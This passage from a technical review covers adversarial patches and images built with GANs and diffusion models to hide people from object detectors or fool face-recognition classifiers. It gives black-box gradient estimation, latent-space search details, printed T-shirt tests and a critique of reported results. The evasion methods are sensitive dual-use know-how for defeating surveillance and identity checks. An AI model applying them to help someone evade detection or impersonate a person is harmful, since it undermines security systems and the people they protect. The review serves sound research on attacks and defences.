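| Daisy from the code of Hu and colleagues | 40.4% |
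| Unconstrained pixel patch | 28.4% |

All the daisies clearly beat the black square, so the basic finding that a generated flower can weaken a person detector replicates. The stronger of the two BigGAN daisies came within four points of the unconstrained patch. The rerun of Hu and colleagues' method is not directly comparable, because their code pastes the patch on each person. The two BigGAN daisies differed by 7.3 points despite having the same listed method and settings, and that gap is larger than most of the differences the transformation papers try to explain.

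### How much of this is chance?

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, measured how much chance affects the results of pixel patches against YOLOv3. They ran the same search ten times with different random seeds. Their success rate, the share of objects that disappear compared with a plain white patch in the same place, varied by up to 3.75 points between runs and by up to 2.15 points within the last five passes of a single run. They also started searches from black, white, grey and two kinds of random noise. None was clearly best, although searches from one kind of noise converged faster.

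Latent searches appear to be less repeatable. Ten runs that span 3.75 points have a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 if their scores are normally distributed. The scores of the three untransformed GAN patches in the *Supplemental Materials* have a standard deviation of 4.44. The two studies use different scores, and three runs give a poor estimate of spread, but a latent search could plausibly depend more on its starting point because it can reach only the pictures near its path through the latent space.

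*Suppress with a Patch* also includes a case where training with a transformation clearly helped. A pixel patch trained at the centre of the image had a success rate of 95% there, but only about 18% when moved by as little as one pixel. Training at random positions raised the rate to 72.1%. Translation training did not help the GAN dogs, which averaged 34.48% with it and 34.75% without. The dogs had less to learn from it, because people stand in different places in the training photographs. Every dog patch had therefore already appeared at many positions in the image, and the translation test only moved it relative to the body. The lack of improvement may not be due to the limited latent space.

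Most of the disputed effects are smaller than the noise in the results. The gains reported for rotation and for all the transformations together are each about three points. If results vary between starting codes with a standard deviation of four points, detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 28 searches per condition. Hu and colleagues ran three searches for rotation and one for the full set.

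## Searching the latent space without the target's gradients

Hu and colleagues made their dog patch by backpropagating through the detector, which requires a copy of it. Lapid and colleagues assume that the attacker can only submit images and read the boxes and scores that come back, so they estimate the gradient from the detector's responses to many slightly different patches. They avoid surrogate models, which take time to train and work best when the attacker knows the target's architecture and training data.

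### Estimating a gradient from a population of patches

The method is an evolution strategy, which repeatedly tries random variations on a current solution. In each round, the program draws *n* noise vectors *ε*₁, …, *εₙ* from a standard normal distribution, scales them by a small number *σ* and adds each one to the current code *z*. The generator turns the resulting codes into a population of *n* patches. The program pastes each patch into training photographs, runs the detector and computes a loss *Lᵢ*. The estimated gradient and the update are

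$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad z\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(z-\alpha\,\hat g,\,-\tau,\,\tau\big),$$

where *α* is the step size and *τ* = 10. The paper's pseudocode leaves out both the current code and the minus sign, but its formula for the update includes them.

The estimate works because the loss at a nearby point *z* + *σε* is roughly *L*(*z*) + *σ* *ε*·∇*L*. Multiplying this by *ε* and averaging over many draws removes the first term, because the noise has mean zero, and turns the second into *σ*∇*L*, because the entries of the noise are independent and have variance 1. Dividing by *σ* leaves the gradient.

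For example, take a code with two entries, *z* = (0.5, −0.3), where the loss is 0.6 and the true gradient, unknown to the attacker, is (2, −1). With *σ* = 0.1 and four conveniently round noise vectors, the detector's scores give:

| Noise | Loss | Loss × noise |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.7 | (0.7, 0.7) |
| (1, −1) | 0.9 | (0.9, −0.9) |
| (−1, 1) | 0.3 | (−0.3, 0.3) |
| (−1, −1) | 0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) |

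The last column adds up to (0.8, −0.4). Dividing by *nσ* = 0.4 gives (2, −1), the true gradient. A step of size 0.05 moves the code to (0.4, −0.25) and lowers the loss to about 0.35.

Real draws of noise vectors are less balanced. If the fourth vector were (0, −1), its loss would be 0.7 and the estimate would be (3.25, −1.5). Almost half of the 3.25 comes from the 0.6 that all four losses share, which no longer cancels because the noise vectors don't add up to zero. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that tries every noise vector in both directions and takes the difference between the two scores, so the shared part cancels exactly. This requires two queries per vector.

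### What the search minimises

The loss has three terms:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}D^{\,j}_{\text{obj}}(I'_i)\,D^{\,j}_{\text{person}}(I'_i)\;+\;0.1\,\mathrm{TV}\big(G(z)\big)\;+\;\lambda_{\text{cls}}\,L_{\text{cls}}\big(G(z)\big).$$

The detection term multiplies objectness by "person" probability for each person the detector finds in an edited photograph *I′ᵢ*, then sums the products, whereas Hu and colleagues used only the highest product. The second term is total variation, which encourages smoothness. The third is the loss of a ResNet-50 classifier for the class the patch should resemble. The attacker runs this classifier locally, so this term requires no extra queries to the detector.

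Lapid and colleagues added the classifier because the generator's patches were often very abstract, which is unsurprising with a latent bound as loose as *τ* = 10.

### How well the patches work

An earlier version of the paper reports tests on YOLOv3-tiny and YOLOv4-tiny with the INRIA photographs. Each patch covered 25% of the person's bounding box. The researchers tried populations of 50, 70, 90 and 110 with a class weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and compared the results with other black-box searches. The table gives mAP in percent:

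| Search | Space | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Pixels | 79.64 | 79.62 |
| Estimated gradient, best of four | Pixels | 77.71 | 77.91 |
| Random search, best of two | Latent | 72.65 | 72.19 |
| Square Attack | Pixels | 55.60 | 53.61 |
| Evolution strategy, best of eight | Latent | 23.2 | 16.3 |
| Evolution strategy, mean of eight | Latent | 28.4 | 25.1 |

Combining the latent space with the estimated gradient lowers mAP by more than 50 points, while either one alone has little effect. Even the worst of the eight settings beats every other method by about 20 points.

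Increasing the class term's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 made the patches less effective, raising the average mAP from 26.4% to 30.5% on YOLOv3-tiny and from 21.3% to 28.9% on YOLOv4-tiny. Population size had no consistent effect. On YOLOv4-tiny, a population of 70 gave both the best result (16.3%, at the lower class weight) and the worst (33.3%, at the higher). The researchers suggest that a small population helps by making the search explore more, but there was only one patch per setting, so differences between runs could explain the pattern.

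Access to gradients still seems to help. Hu and colleagues' dog patches scored 10.02% and 8.67% on the same two detectors while covering only 20% of the box. The latest version of Lapid and colleagues' paper tests five detectors and includes two white-box attacks. Its black-box patch beats both attacks on L-DETR, a lightweight transformer-based detector, but only the weaker one on YOLOv5s and SSD-L. A white-box attacker could ignore the gradients and run the black-box search, so the L-DETR result means the white-box searches missed a better patch.

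The latest version gives the search a budget of 110,000 queries. If one query means scoring one patch, that allows 1,000 rounds with a population of 110. Each score is an average over photographs, so the detector may process many more than 110,000 images. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* raises the separate concern that testing under heavy random variation can obscure whether a patch suppresses detections in an image without that variation.

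There is limited evidence that the patches work when printed. The earlier version includes photographs, taken in bright and dim light, of printed patches hiding a person from the two detectors. It reports no success rate and does not test an ordinary printed picture for comparison. The latest version leaves physical tests to future work.

### Why a short code needs fewer queries

A 128-by-128 colour patch, the size of BigGAN's output in these first tests, has 49,152 pixel values. Estimating a single gradient by changing one input at a time in both directions would take 98,304 queries in pixel space and 240 for a latent code of 120 numbers. The evolution strategy uses fewer queries because it changes every entry at once and estimates the gradient only roughly.

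How rough depends on the number of entries *d*. If the loss is locally linear and the part shared by all the scores has been removed, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}.$$

With 70 samples, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is 0.61 for the latent code and 0.04 for the pixels, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means the estimate is perpendicular to the true gradient and therefore useless. Matching the latent estimate's accuracy in pixel space would take about 28,000 samples per step.

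However, the latent search follows only the part of the pixel gradient that the generator can reproduce. If BigGAN's 120 directions were random directions in pixel space, they would capture about 5% of the gradient's length, and the overall cosine would be about 0.03, slightly worse than searching the pixels directly. A short code therefore helps only if its directions affect the detector more than random ones do. BigGAN's probably do, because they change whole shapes and areas of colour instead of scattered pixels. Square Attack's results are consistent with this. It also searches pixel space, but it recolours whole squares, and it did more than 20 points better than the pixel search with estimated gradients.

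Larger latent spaces can also be useful. Chen and colleagues search the latent arrays of Stable Diffusion, which contain thousands of numbers, and attack image classifiers with only 60 queries at each of six points in the denoising process. The paired-noise estimate lowered the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 24.2%, compared with 79.6% for a method that changed one latent entry at a time.

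### When the classifier returns only a label

Some services return only the most likely label, without the scores that the evolution strategy needs. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) attacks face classifiers under this restriction. Its method, Latent-HSJA, moves the existing HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) from pixel space into the latent space of StyleGAN2.

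The attacker chooses a source photograph, which the result should resemble, and a target photograph of the person whose name the classifier should output. An encoder network converts both into arrays of 18 × 512 numbers, *w*ₛ for the source and *w*ₜ for the target. The search starts at *w*ₜ, where the classifier already gives the target label, and solves

$$\min_{w}\;\|w-w_s\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(w))=y_t.$$

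At the start, the picture shows the target person, so the target's label is correct. The picture becomes an adversarial example only once it looks like the source and still has the target's label.

The search first uses repeated halving to find where the label changes on the line from *w*ₜ to *w*ₛ. At that boundary it tries small random changes *uₖ* and estimates which way leads back into the target class:

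$$\hat v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\phi_k\,u_k,$$

where *φₖ* is 1 if the classifier still gives the target label and −1 if it doesn't. Away from the boundary, every small change would get the same label and the answers would carry no information about direction. The search takes a step along *v̂*, returns to the boundary on the way to *w*ₛ, and repeats. This gradually brings the code closer to the source.

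The starting point depends on the encoder, because the picture rebuilt from the target photograph's code must keep the photograph's label. Na and colleagues rejected encoders that optimise a separate code for each photograph, since these can overfit and make the attack fail. An attacker without a target photograph could generate random faces until the classifier labels one as the target. A StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, the dataset also used for the classifier, produced a face for 301 of the 307 identities within 5,000 queries and for all of them within 40,000. A generator trained on a different face dataset produced faces for 305 identities within 80,000 queries. These faces are only starting points for the attack, because they may actually resemble the target.

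The main tests used 100 encoded photographs and a ResNet-18 classifier. SIM is a similarity score from a face-recognition network, and higher means more alike. For the 307-identity task, the results were:

| Queries | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM, pixel HSJA | 0.538 | 0.569 | 0.728 | 0.821 | 0.895 |
| SIM, Latent-HSJA | 0.665 | 0.719 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
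| LPIPS, pixel HSJA | 0.313 | 0.287 | 0.132 | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| LPIPS, Latent-HSJA | 0.164 | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.049 |

The latent search is clearly better with a few thousand queries, but it then almost stops improving, and the pixel search overtakes it. Na and colleagues suggest combining the two. They also tested Clarifai's celebrity-recognition service, with the company's permission. The service can recognize more than 10,000 people and charged $0.001 per query. Five runs, each using about 20,000 queries and costing about $20, reached an average SIM of only 0.694.

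The attack succeeds in every run by construction, because the search keeps only images that the classifier assigns to the target label. But Chen and colleagues adapted Latent-HSJA to a diffusion model and found that many of its images returned to their original class when saved as ordinary 8-bit files, which round each colour value to one of 256 levels. ResNet-50 classified 37.9% of the saved images correctly after a search of 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200, because the longer search brought the images closer to the originals. For a score-based search with 360 queries, the figure was 20.8%. Latent-HSJA would probably close some of that gap if it stopped slightly beyond the decision boundary instead of on it.

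### What the smaller space gives up

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, attribute Latent-HSJA's plateau to two effects of compression. A generator with *k* inputs can reach at most a *k*-dimensional surface in pixel space, and that surface may contain no adversarial image close to the photograph. Encoding and decoding also lose fine texture. But this loss of texture cannot explain the plateau in the table, because Na and colleagues compared each result with the rebuilt source, *G*(*w*ₛ), not with the photograph. A more likely explanation is that the surface contains few closer adversarial faces, or that the search fails to find them.

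Khine and colleagues avoid the lost texture by adding only the difference between two decoded images to the photograph *x*:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+G(z)-G(z_s),$$

where *zₛ* is the code of *x*. With *z* = *zₛ*, this returns the photograph exactly. They also argue that it expands the search to as many as 2*k* dimensions, but their theorem covers differences between any two codes. For a given photograph, *zₛ* is fixed and only *z* varies, so the search still has at most *k* dimensions. The formula just shifts the surface so that it passes through the photograph.

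The shift seems to help a lot. They compared their method with CGBA, which uses the same kind of boundary search on pixels, by measuring the average Euclidean size of the change needed to alter the label. After 10,000 queries, the latent method needed a smaller change on five of six standard classifiers. On the sixth, a vision transformer, it was ahead after 1,000 queries (11.0 against 13.2), level after 2,500 and behind after 10,000 (3.1 against 1.7). Their comparison with Latent-HSJA is less reliable. They repeat the figures from Na and colleagues' paper but describe SIM as structural similarity, when in that paper it is a face-recognition score, so the reported rise in SIM from 0.81 to 0.9999 may partly reflect a different measure.

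## Starting from a chosen picture with a diffusion model

The GAN patches start from a random code, so the attacker can choose to make a dog but not a particular dog. The starting code also affects how strong the final patch is. A diffusion model gives the attacker more control because the search can start from a text description or an existing picture.

Evidence from pixel patches suggests that some starting images matter more than others. Against the object detector YOLOv3, none of the plain or noisy starting images that Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried was clearly best. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, however, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) optimised patches on a surrogate model to make other face-recognition models mistake one person for another. Patches that started as the target person's face transferred significantly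 better than those that started as the attacker's own face. A grey square and a square of noise are equally meaningless to a detector, whereas the target's face already has the features that face-recognition models use.

Xiao and colleagues also found that as they allowed larger pixel changes, transfer first improved and then got worse. They conclude that pixel space contains many patches that fool only the surrogate, and that the search easily gets stuck on one of them. To avoid this, they searched the latent space of a face generator, starting from a random code, so that the patch could only contain face-like features.

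### Starting from noise

The diffusion attack closest to the GAN method is the Latent Diffusion Patch, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*. They trained an autoencoder and a diffusion model on about 5,000 photographs of cats. The search starts from random noise, an array of 64 × 64 × 20 numbers, and changes it until the cat image the model generates from it hides a person from a detector.

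Instead of putting the noise in a box, they describe it by a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and set *z* = *μ* + *σε*, where *ε* is standard normal noise. The search changes *μ* and *σ*, and the loss includes the penalty

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1\right).$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the distribution of the noise is from a standard normal distribution. (In the paper, *μ* appears without the square, but the penalty would then fall without limit as *μ* became more negative.) It is zero at *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, about 0.13 if the mean moves to 0.5, and about 0.32 if the standard deviation drops to 0.5. The penalty keeps the average squared size of an entry, *μ*² + *σ*², close to 1. It therefore favours codes of the length used in training, unlike the box around the origin.

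Thirty people rated the cats' naturalness at 87.3 out of 100 on average. The detector sometimes labelled the printed patch as a cat, whereas Chen and colleagues say that detectors did not recognise the GAN's Pomeranian as a dog. The cat label is useful evidence of realism from a model rather than a person, though an operator could still notice a cat reported at chest height. The printed patch had a 75% success rate indoors against YOLOv3, with the patch on cardboard and a phone two to three metres away.

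### Starting from a generated picture

Lin and colleagues first have Stable Diffusion draw a picture from a prompt such as "A high quality photo of a car". This picture, in compressed form, is what the search changes. At each step, the program mixes the current picture *x*₀ with fresh random noise *ε*,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

and denoises the mixture using the same prompt. It pastes the result on the people in the training photographs and backpropagates the detector's loss to *x*₀. The number *α*ₜ falls from 1 for a clean picture to almost 0 for pure noise.

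The attack adds noise to the chosen picture up to step 500 of 1,000. With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the mixture at this halfway point is about 0.53 times the picture plus 0.85 times the noise, so it contains more noise than picture. Three large denoising steps then produce a clean image. Each time, the denoiser and the prompt pull the picture back towards an ordinary photograph of the subject, which takes the place of an explicit bound on the search.

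Lin and colleagues recommend adding noise for 40% to 60% of the full path. Below about 30%, the fresh noise changed too little, and the results resembled those of the GAN method. Above about 70%, the gradient faded and training took longer. With pure noise, the starting picture has no influence on the result, so the gradient is zero.

Removing the prompt after drawing the first picture barely strengthened the attack, lowering the mAP on YOLOv4-tiny from 8.45% to 8.21%, but the patch stopped looking natural. The picture's subject mattered a little more, with a car giving an mAP of 7.75% on the same detector.

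These two attacks can be compared with the GAN dog on the INRIA photographs. Each figure is the mAP on the detector used in the search:

| Detector | GAN, random code | Diffusion, random noise (Chen and colleagues) | Diffusion, generated picture (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06% | 11.73% | 11.62% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 31.96% | 28.53% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02% | 13.36% or 13.76% | 8.31% |
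| YOLOv4 | 22.63% | 19.34% or 26.34% | 14.47% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67% | 15.48% | 8.45% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47% | – | 37.81% |

Chen and colleagues give two different figures for each of two detectors, and on YOLOv4 their cat is a stronger attack than the dog by only one of those figures. The generated pictures are at least as strong as the dog in every comparison, but three of the six leads are under two points. The difference in appearance was clearer: when Lin and colleagues showed people one of their diffusion patches beside a GAN patch made for the same detector, between 64.0% and 93.0% found the diffusion patch more natural, depending on the detector.

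But the diffusion patch did not transfer better. Of the patches made for YOLOv4-tiny, the diffusion patch averaged 38.35% across nine detectors and the GAN patch 36.99%. On YOLOv4, the diffusion patch scored 68.89%, making it a weaker attack than an unoptimised picture, which scored 63.55%. When printed on a T-shirt and filmed from about two metres, a diffusion patch lowered the score for the wearer to 23.33% indoors and 22.72% outdoors. Hu and colleagues' shirt was noticeably weaker outdoors than indoors.

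The table does not isolate the effect of the starting point, because the models also differed. Chen and colleagues used a model trained only on cats, and Lin and colleagues used one trained on a wide range of captioned pictures. No one has compared starting from noise, a generated picture and a photograph with everything else unchanged.

### Finding the code of a given picture

Lin and colleagues chose generated pictures because a diffusion model may not represent an arbitrary photograph well, and the photograph may fit the prompt poorly. In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) wanted the attacker to use any picture, so they had to solve this problem first. They renamed the method from DiffPatch in a revision, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note.

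The program first captions the picture automatically and replaces its background with a plain colour. The autoencoder then compresses the picture into an array *z*₀. The program must then find the noisy array from which Stable Diffusion would have produced *z*₀.

DDIM inversion runs the denoising steps backwards. An ordinary step uses the U-Net, the network that predicts the noise in an array, to get from *z*ₜ₊₁ to the cleaner *z*ₜ. Undoing that step exactly would require the U-Net's prediction at *z*ₜ₊₁, but the program doesn't have *z*ₜ₊₁ yet, so it uses the prediction at *z*ₜ instead. The two predictions are close when the steps are small, but the errors add up.

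Guidance makes the problem worse. At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the caption and once with an empty caption, and exaggerates the difference by a factor *w*:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=w\,\varepsilon(\text{caption})+(1-w)\,\varepsilon(\text{empty}).$$

The usual value is *w* = 7.5. If the two predictions for some entry are 0.30 and 0.20, the guided prediction is 0.95, far above both. This exaggeration makes pictures follow their captions, but it also magnifies small errors. A picture inverted without guidance and regenerated with it can look different from the original.

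Null-text optimisation, an earlier technique from image editing, corrects for this. Wang and colleagues first invert the picture with *w* = 1, so that guidance has no effect, and record the array at every step. They then denoise with *w* = 7.5 and, at each step, adjust the numbers that represent the empty caption until the result lands close to the recorded array:

$$\min_{\phi_t}\left\|z^{*}_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\phi_t,C)\right\|_2^2.$$

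Here *z*\* is the recorded array, *z̄*ₜ is the current one, *C* is the caption and *φ*ₜ is the adjusted empty caption. Ten small adjustments per step are enough for a nearly perfect copy of the picture. The U-Net's weights stay frozen, but each step has its own set of adjusted numbers, fitted to this one picture.

The adjusted captions are an exact fit only for the recorded path. When the attack changes the noisy array, decoding follows a different path, so nearby codes may not decode to natural pictures even if the original code reproduces the starting picture perfectly. This is one reason to keep the change small.

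### Why the search begins halfway

Full generation takes 50 denoising steps in this attack, but Wang and colleagues invert the picture only as far as step 25 and change the array there. They found that searches over the full path often lost the subject of the picture and made the picture look less natural.

One explanation is that small changes build up. If each step enlarged a deviation by, say, 5%, the deviation would grow 3.4-fold over 25 steps and 11.5-fold over 50. The halfway array also still contains much of the picture, including its overall layout, while the array at the start of the full path contains almost nothing of the picture except what the inversion has encoded in the noise.

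The program bounds *δ*, the change to the halfway array, in latent space by resetting any entry above 0.5 or below −0.5 after each update. This limit on the infinity norm makes the allowed region a box, although the paper calls it a sphere. The box is centred on the code of the chosen picture, whereas Hu and colleagues' box was centred on the origin. The bound therefore keeps the result close to this particular picture, not just to the general type of picture.

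Entries of the halfway array typically have a size of about 1, so a change of 0.5 is considerable. For a 512-by-512 picture, the array has 16,384 entries and a typical length of 128. If every entry moved by 0.5, the array would move a distance of 64, half its typical length. The search can also reach the 0.5 limit quickly, because at the learning rate of 0.003 an entry needs about 170 updates in the same direction, and a run has about 4,000. The GAN search needed roughly 5,000 such updates to reach its default limit of 50, so the limit probably affects the outcome much more here.

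### Skipping the denoising network

To find the exact gradient, the program would have to store the U-Net's internal values for all 25 steps, which can exceed the memory of a graphics card. Wang and colleagues use an approximation from earlier work. A single denoising step has the form

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\;z_t+b_t\,\tilde\varepsilon(z_t),$$

where *b*ₜ is a fixed number. A change to *z*ₜ affects the result directly, through the first term, and indirectly, through the U-Net's prediction in the second. The approximation ignores the indirect effect by treating the prediction as a constant.

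The direct factors of successive steps then cancel, because the top of each fraction is the bottom of another. With *α*₀ = 1, all that remains of the 25 steps is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_{T/2}}},$$

where *T*/2 marks the halfway point. With the standard noise schedule, this is slightly less than 2. The approximate gradient for the halfway array is therefore the gradient for the finished, compressed picture, multiplied by a single number. The number itself hardly matters, because the Adam optimiser rescales each entry's step anyway. In effect, the program works out how the finished picture should change and makes the same change halfway along the path.

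The approximation works if the denoising steps carry changes through roughly intact, which is more plausible over a short path. For example, if compressed pictures followed a standard normal distribution, ideal denoising would leave every code unchanged, and the correct factor would be 1. The approximation gives just under 2 for the half path but more than 10 for the full one, so the part it ignores is much larger over the full path.

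There are other ways to deal with the memory problem. Lin and colleagues backpropagate through their denoising, but they use only three steps. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) starts from random noise and backpropagates through all 35 steps of Stable Diffusion to make pictures that fool a detector of AI-generated images. An exact gradient over a long path is therefore feasible, and testing whether it finds stronger patches would be a useful check on BadPatch.

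An attacker can also skip the denoising. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes a network that outputs a change to the compressed picture, and the autoencoder decodes the result directly into a patch. A penalty discourages large changes but sets no strict limit on them, so the paper's claim that the design guarantees a natural result is too strong.

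### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues varied the radius of the box and measured the attack success rate and the CLIP similarity between the patch and its description. They score attack success with a confidence threshold and an overlap threshold of 0.5, so the rate is presumably the share of people without any detection box that passes both.

| Radius of the box | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
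| ASR | 57.0% | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| Similarity to the description | 75.6% | 73.2% | 63.9% |

Going from 0.3 to 0.5 raises ASR by 6.0 points and lowers CLIP similarity by 2.4. The next increase raises ASR by only 4.4 points and lowers similarity by 9.3, so 0.5 is a sensible choice. The GAN patches had no such measurement, although CLIP similarity is only a rough stand-in for human judgement.

Starting at step 25 gave a high attack success rate and a better match to the description than longer paths did. Lin and colleagues also chose the middle of the path, but they add fresh noise at every update, whereas Wang and colleagues always use the noise found by inversion.

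The mask marks which part of the square image belongs to the subject. The program shrinks the mask to the size of the latent array and cancels any change outside it. Without the mask, details of the subject became visibly distorted. The mask also lets the attacker make patches that follow the subject's outline, though these are somewhat weaker than square ones. On YOLOv4-tiny, random noise had an attack success rate of 26.9% as a square patch and 20.7% as an irregular patch of the same area.

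Wang and colleagues' loss averages the confidence over all predicted boxes that sufficiently overlap a true box, whereas the GAN attack's loss uses only the most confident detection in each photograph. If three people are detected with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the GAN attack's loss is 0.9 and pushes down only the first, while the averaged loss is 0.8 and pushes down all three. Training with the averaged loss was steadier and reached a high ASR sooner.

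The new loss leaves out boxes that overlap the true box too little, so it does not penalize a box that has shrunk to someone's upper body. Cao and colleagues showed that such boxes can make an attack look successful when the detector is still reporting the person. The ablation does not test this drawback.

The last ablation repeats the whole procedure, using the finished patch as the new starting picture:

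| Detector | ASR, one round | ASR, two rounds | Similarity, one round | Similarity, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 82.9% | 86.1% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.5% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 65.6% | 69.9% | 73.2% | 60.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3% | 38.5% | 72.9% | 60.8% |

On Faster R-CNN, the second round raises ASR by only 1.2 points and lowers similarity by 12.1 points. It also weakens the latent bound, because the box is now centred on the altered patch. Two rounds can move an entry by about 1 in total, so the stated radius of 0.5 no longer limits the distance from the attacker's chosen picture. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use two rounds for their main results.

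### How much does BadPatch add?

Wang and colleagues tested their patches and earlier ones on eight detectors. In the table below, the search for every optimised patch used YOLOv4-tiny. T-SEA is an unconstrained patch designed to transfer between detectors, and the source picture is a BadPatch starting picture before any search. The averages cover the other seven detectors: YOLOv3, YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv4, YOLOv5s, YOLOv7-tiny, Faster R-CNN and DETR.

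| Patch | ASR, YOLOv4-tiny | AP, YOLOv4-tiny | Average ASR, other seven | Average AP, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 30.0% | 56.4% | 19.3% | 68.1% |
| Source picture | 36.9% | 47.8% | 28.1% | 56.5% |
| GAN patch (Hu and colleagues) | 78.9% | 13.7% | 37.1% | 48.1% |
| Generated picture (Lin and colleagues) | 75.0% | 15.6% | 36.0% | 47.8% |
| BadPatch | 79.1% | 9.2% | 40.8% | 42.1% |
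| T-SEA | 56.8% | 12.2% | 40.9% | 20.9% |

On YOLOv4-tiny, BadPatch's ASR is 0.2 points higher than the GAN patch's, which is probably a difference of only a person or two in the 288 test photographs. The lead also depends on the second round. After one round, BadPatch's ASR was 75.5%, 3.4 points below the GAN patch's. BadPatch has a larger lead in AP, and Wang and colleagues report an average ASR lead of 2.6 points when they add three other collections of photographs.

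Without optimisation, the source picture already has an ASR of 36.9% on YOLOv4-tiny, so the search accounts for 42.2 of the 79.1 points. On YOLOv3, the unoptimised picture lowers AP to 53.5%, compared with 72.3% for a plain grey patch. By contrast, the unoptimised picture that Lin and colleagues tested on YOLOv4-tiny scored about the same as the grey patch in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A chosen picture can evidently disturb a detector by itself, so a fair test of an attack that starts from a reference picture needs the same picture, unoptimised, as its baseline.

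BadPatch's clearest advantage over the GAN patch is in transfer. Its average ASR on the seven detectors that the search did not use is 3.7 points higher, mostly because it leads by 7 to 9 points on YOLOv3, YOLOv5s and YOLOv7-tiny. On YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv4 and DETR, the two patches are within a point of each other. However, BadPatch gains only about 13 points over its own source picture on those seven detectors.

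Wang and colleagues' claim that BadPatch matches unconstrained patches holds up better on ASR than on AP. On the other seven detectors, T-SEA has about the same average ASR as BadPatch but half the AP. AP falls when a detector misses people, but also when it reports people who are not there, and a strange pattern may cause more of these false detections than a natural picture does. ASR therefore seems the better measure of whether a person is hidden, but it was also the measure on which BadPatch did best.

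The paper highlights the best result for each detector, which further favours BadPatch. Wang and colleagues made a separate BadPatch for each of the eight detectors, but they represent each earlier method with one patch made for YOLOv2 or YOLOv4-tiny. On Faster R-CNN, for example, this compares a BadPatch optimised on that detector (38.5%) with a GAN patch made for another detector (25.1%).

Even with this advantage, the results on DETR, a transformer-based detector, are weak. A grey patch has an ASR of 34.4% and the source picture 33.6%. The patch optimised on DETR reaches 42.0%, only about eight points more than either. The patch made for Faster R-CNN does slightly better on DETR, at 43.7%, so, as with some of the GAN patches, the search on the target detector did not find the best patch the method could produce.

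A single BadPatch can attack several detectors if the search averages their gradients. One patch trained this way on seven detectors had an average ASR of 56.9% across them, compared with 39.7% for a patch trained on the same seven with Lin and colleagues' method. The BadPatch's ASR on YOLOv4-tiny was 75.5%, only 3.6 points lower than that of the patch made for that detector alone.

Inversion should also make results more repeatable than a random start, because the same picture always gives the same starting code. The order of the training photographs can still vary, and the main table has only one patch per setting, so it cannot show how much inversion reduces the variation.

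### The T-shirt photographs

Wang and colleagues printed nine patches on T-shirts and recruited 20 people, with ethics approval, to photograph them. The resulting dataset, AdvT-shirt-1K, has 1,131 images from laboratories, a campus, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. Some images show one person, and others show groups, some with more than ten people. Boxes mark every person and patch, and the data are public.

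The dataset is more varied than earlier tests of printed naturalistic patches, in which researchers mostly filmed one or two people from a few metres away. Researchers can use it to check whether a detector still finds the wearers and how much the result depends on the confidence threshold. Wang and colleagues did this with YOLOv5s and found that the shirts often evaded it. Because the patches are marked, researchers can also use the images to test defences that try to locate a patch before the detector runs.

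Comparing these shirts with ordinary ones would need more photographs. The source pictures already affected the detectors in the digital test, so the detectors may have missed a wearer in these images partly because of the source picture itself, or because of distance, crowding or poor light. The best control would be photographs of the same people in the same places, wearing shirts printed with the unoptimised pictures.

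Nine designs is also a small number for training a defence. With about 126 photographs per design on average, a network could learn to recognise only those nine designs. Testing it on new photographs of the same shirts would not reveal this, so the test set should contain designs that the network has never seen. Because the images are fixed, they also cannot be used to test a defence against an attacker who knows about it and optimises a new patch to evade it.

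## Changing a photograph through a diffusion model's autoencoder

A patch can show anything without changing the fact that its wearer is a person, but a whole photograph changed to fool a classifier must still show the same subject and should look unedited. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which partly inverts a photograph and changes the resulting noisy array. Shaar and colleagues published the Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) in March 2026. It uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, without the denoising network, and changes the compressed photograph directly.

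### The search and its soft budget

The encoder compresses a 256-by-256 photograph from 196,608 pixel values to 4,096 numbers. The attacker then takes 150 steps to minimise
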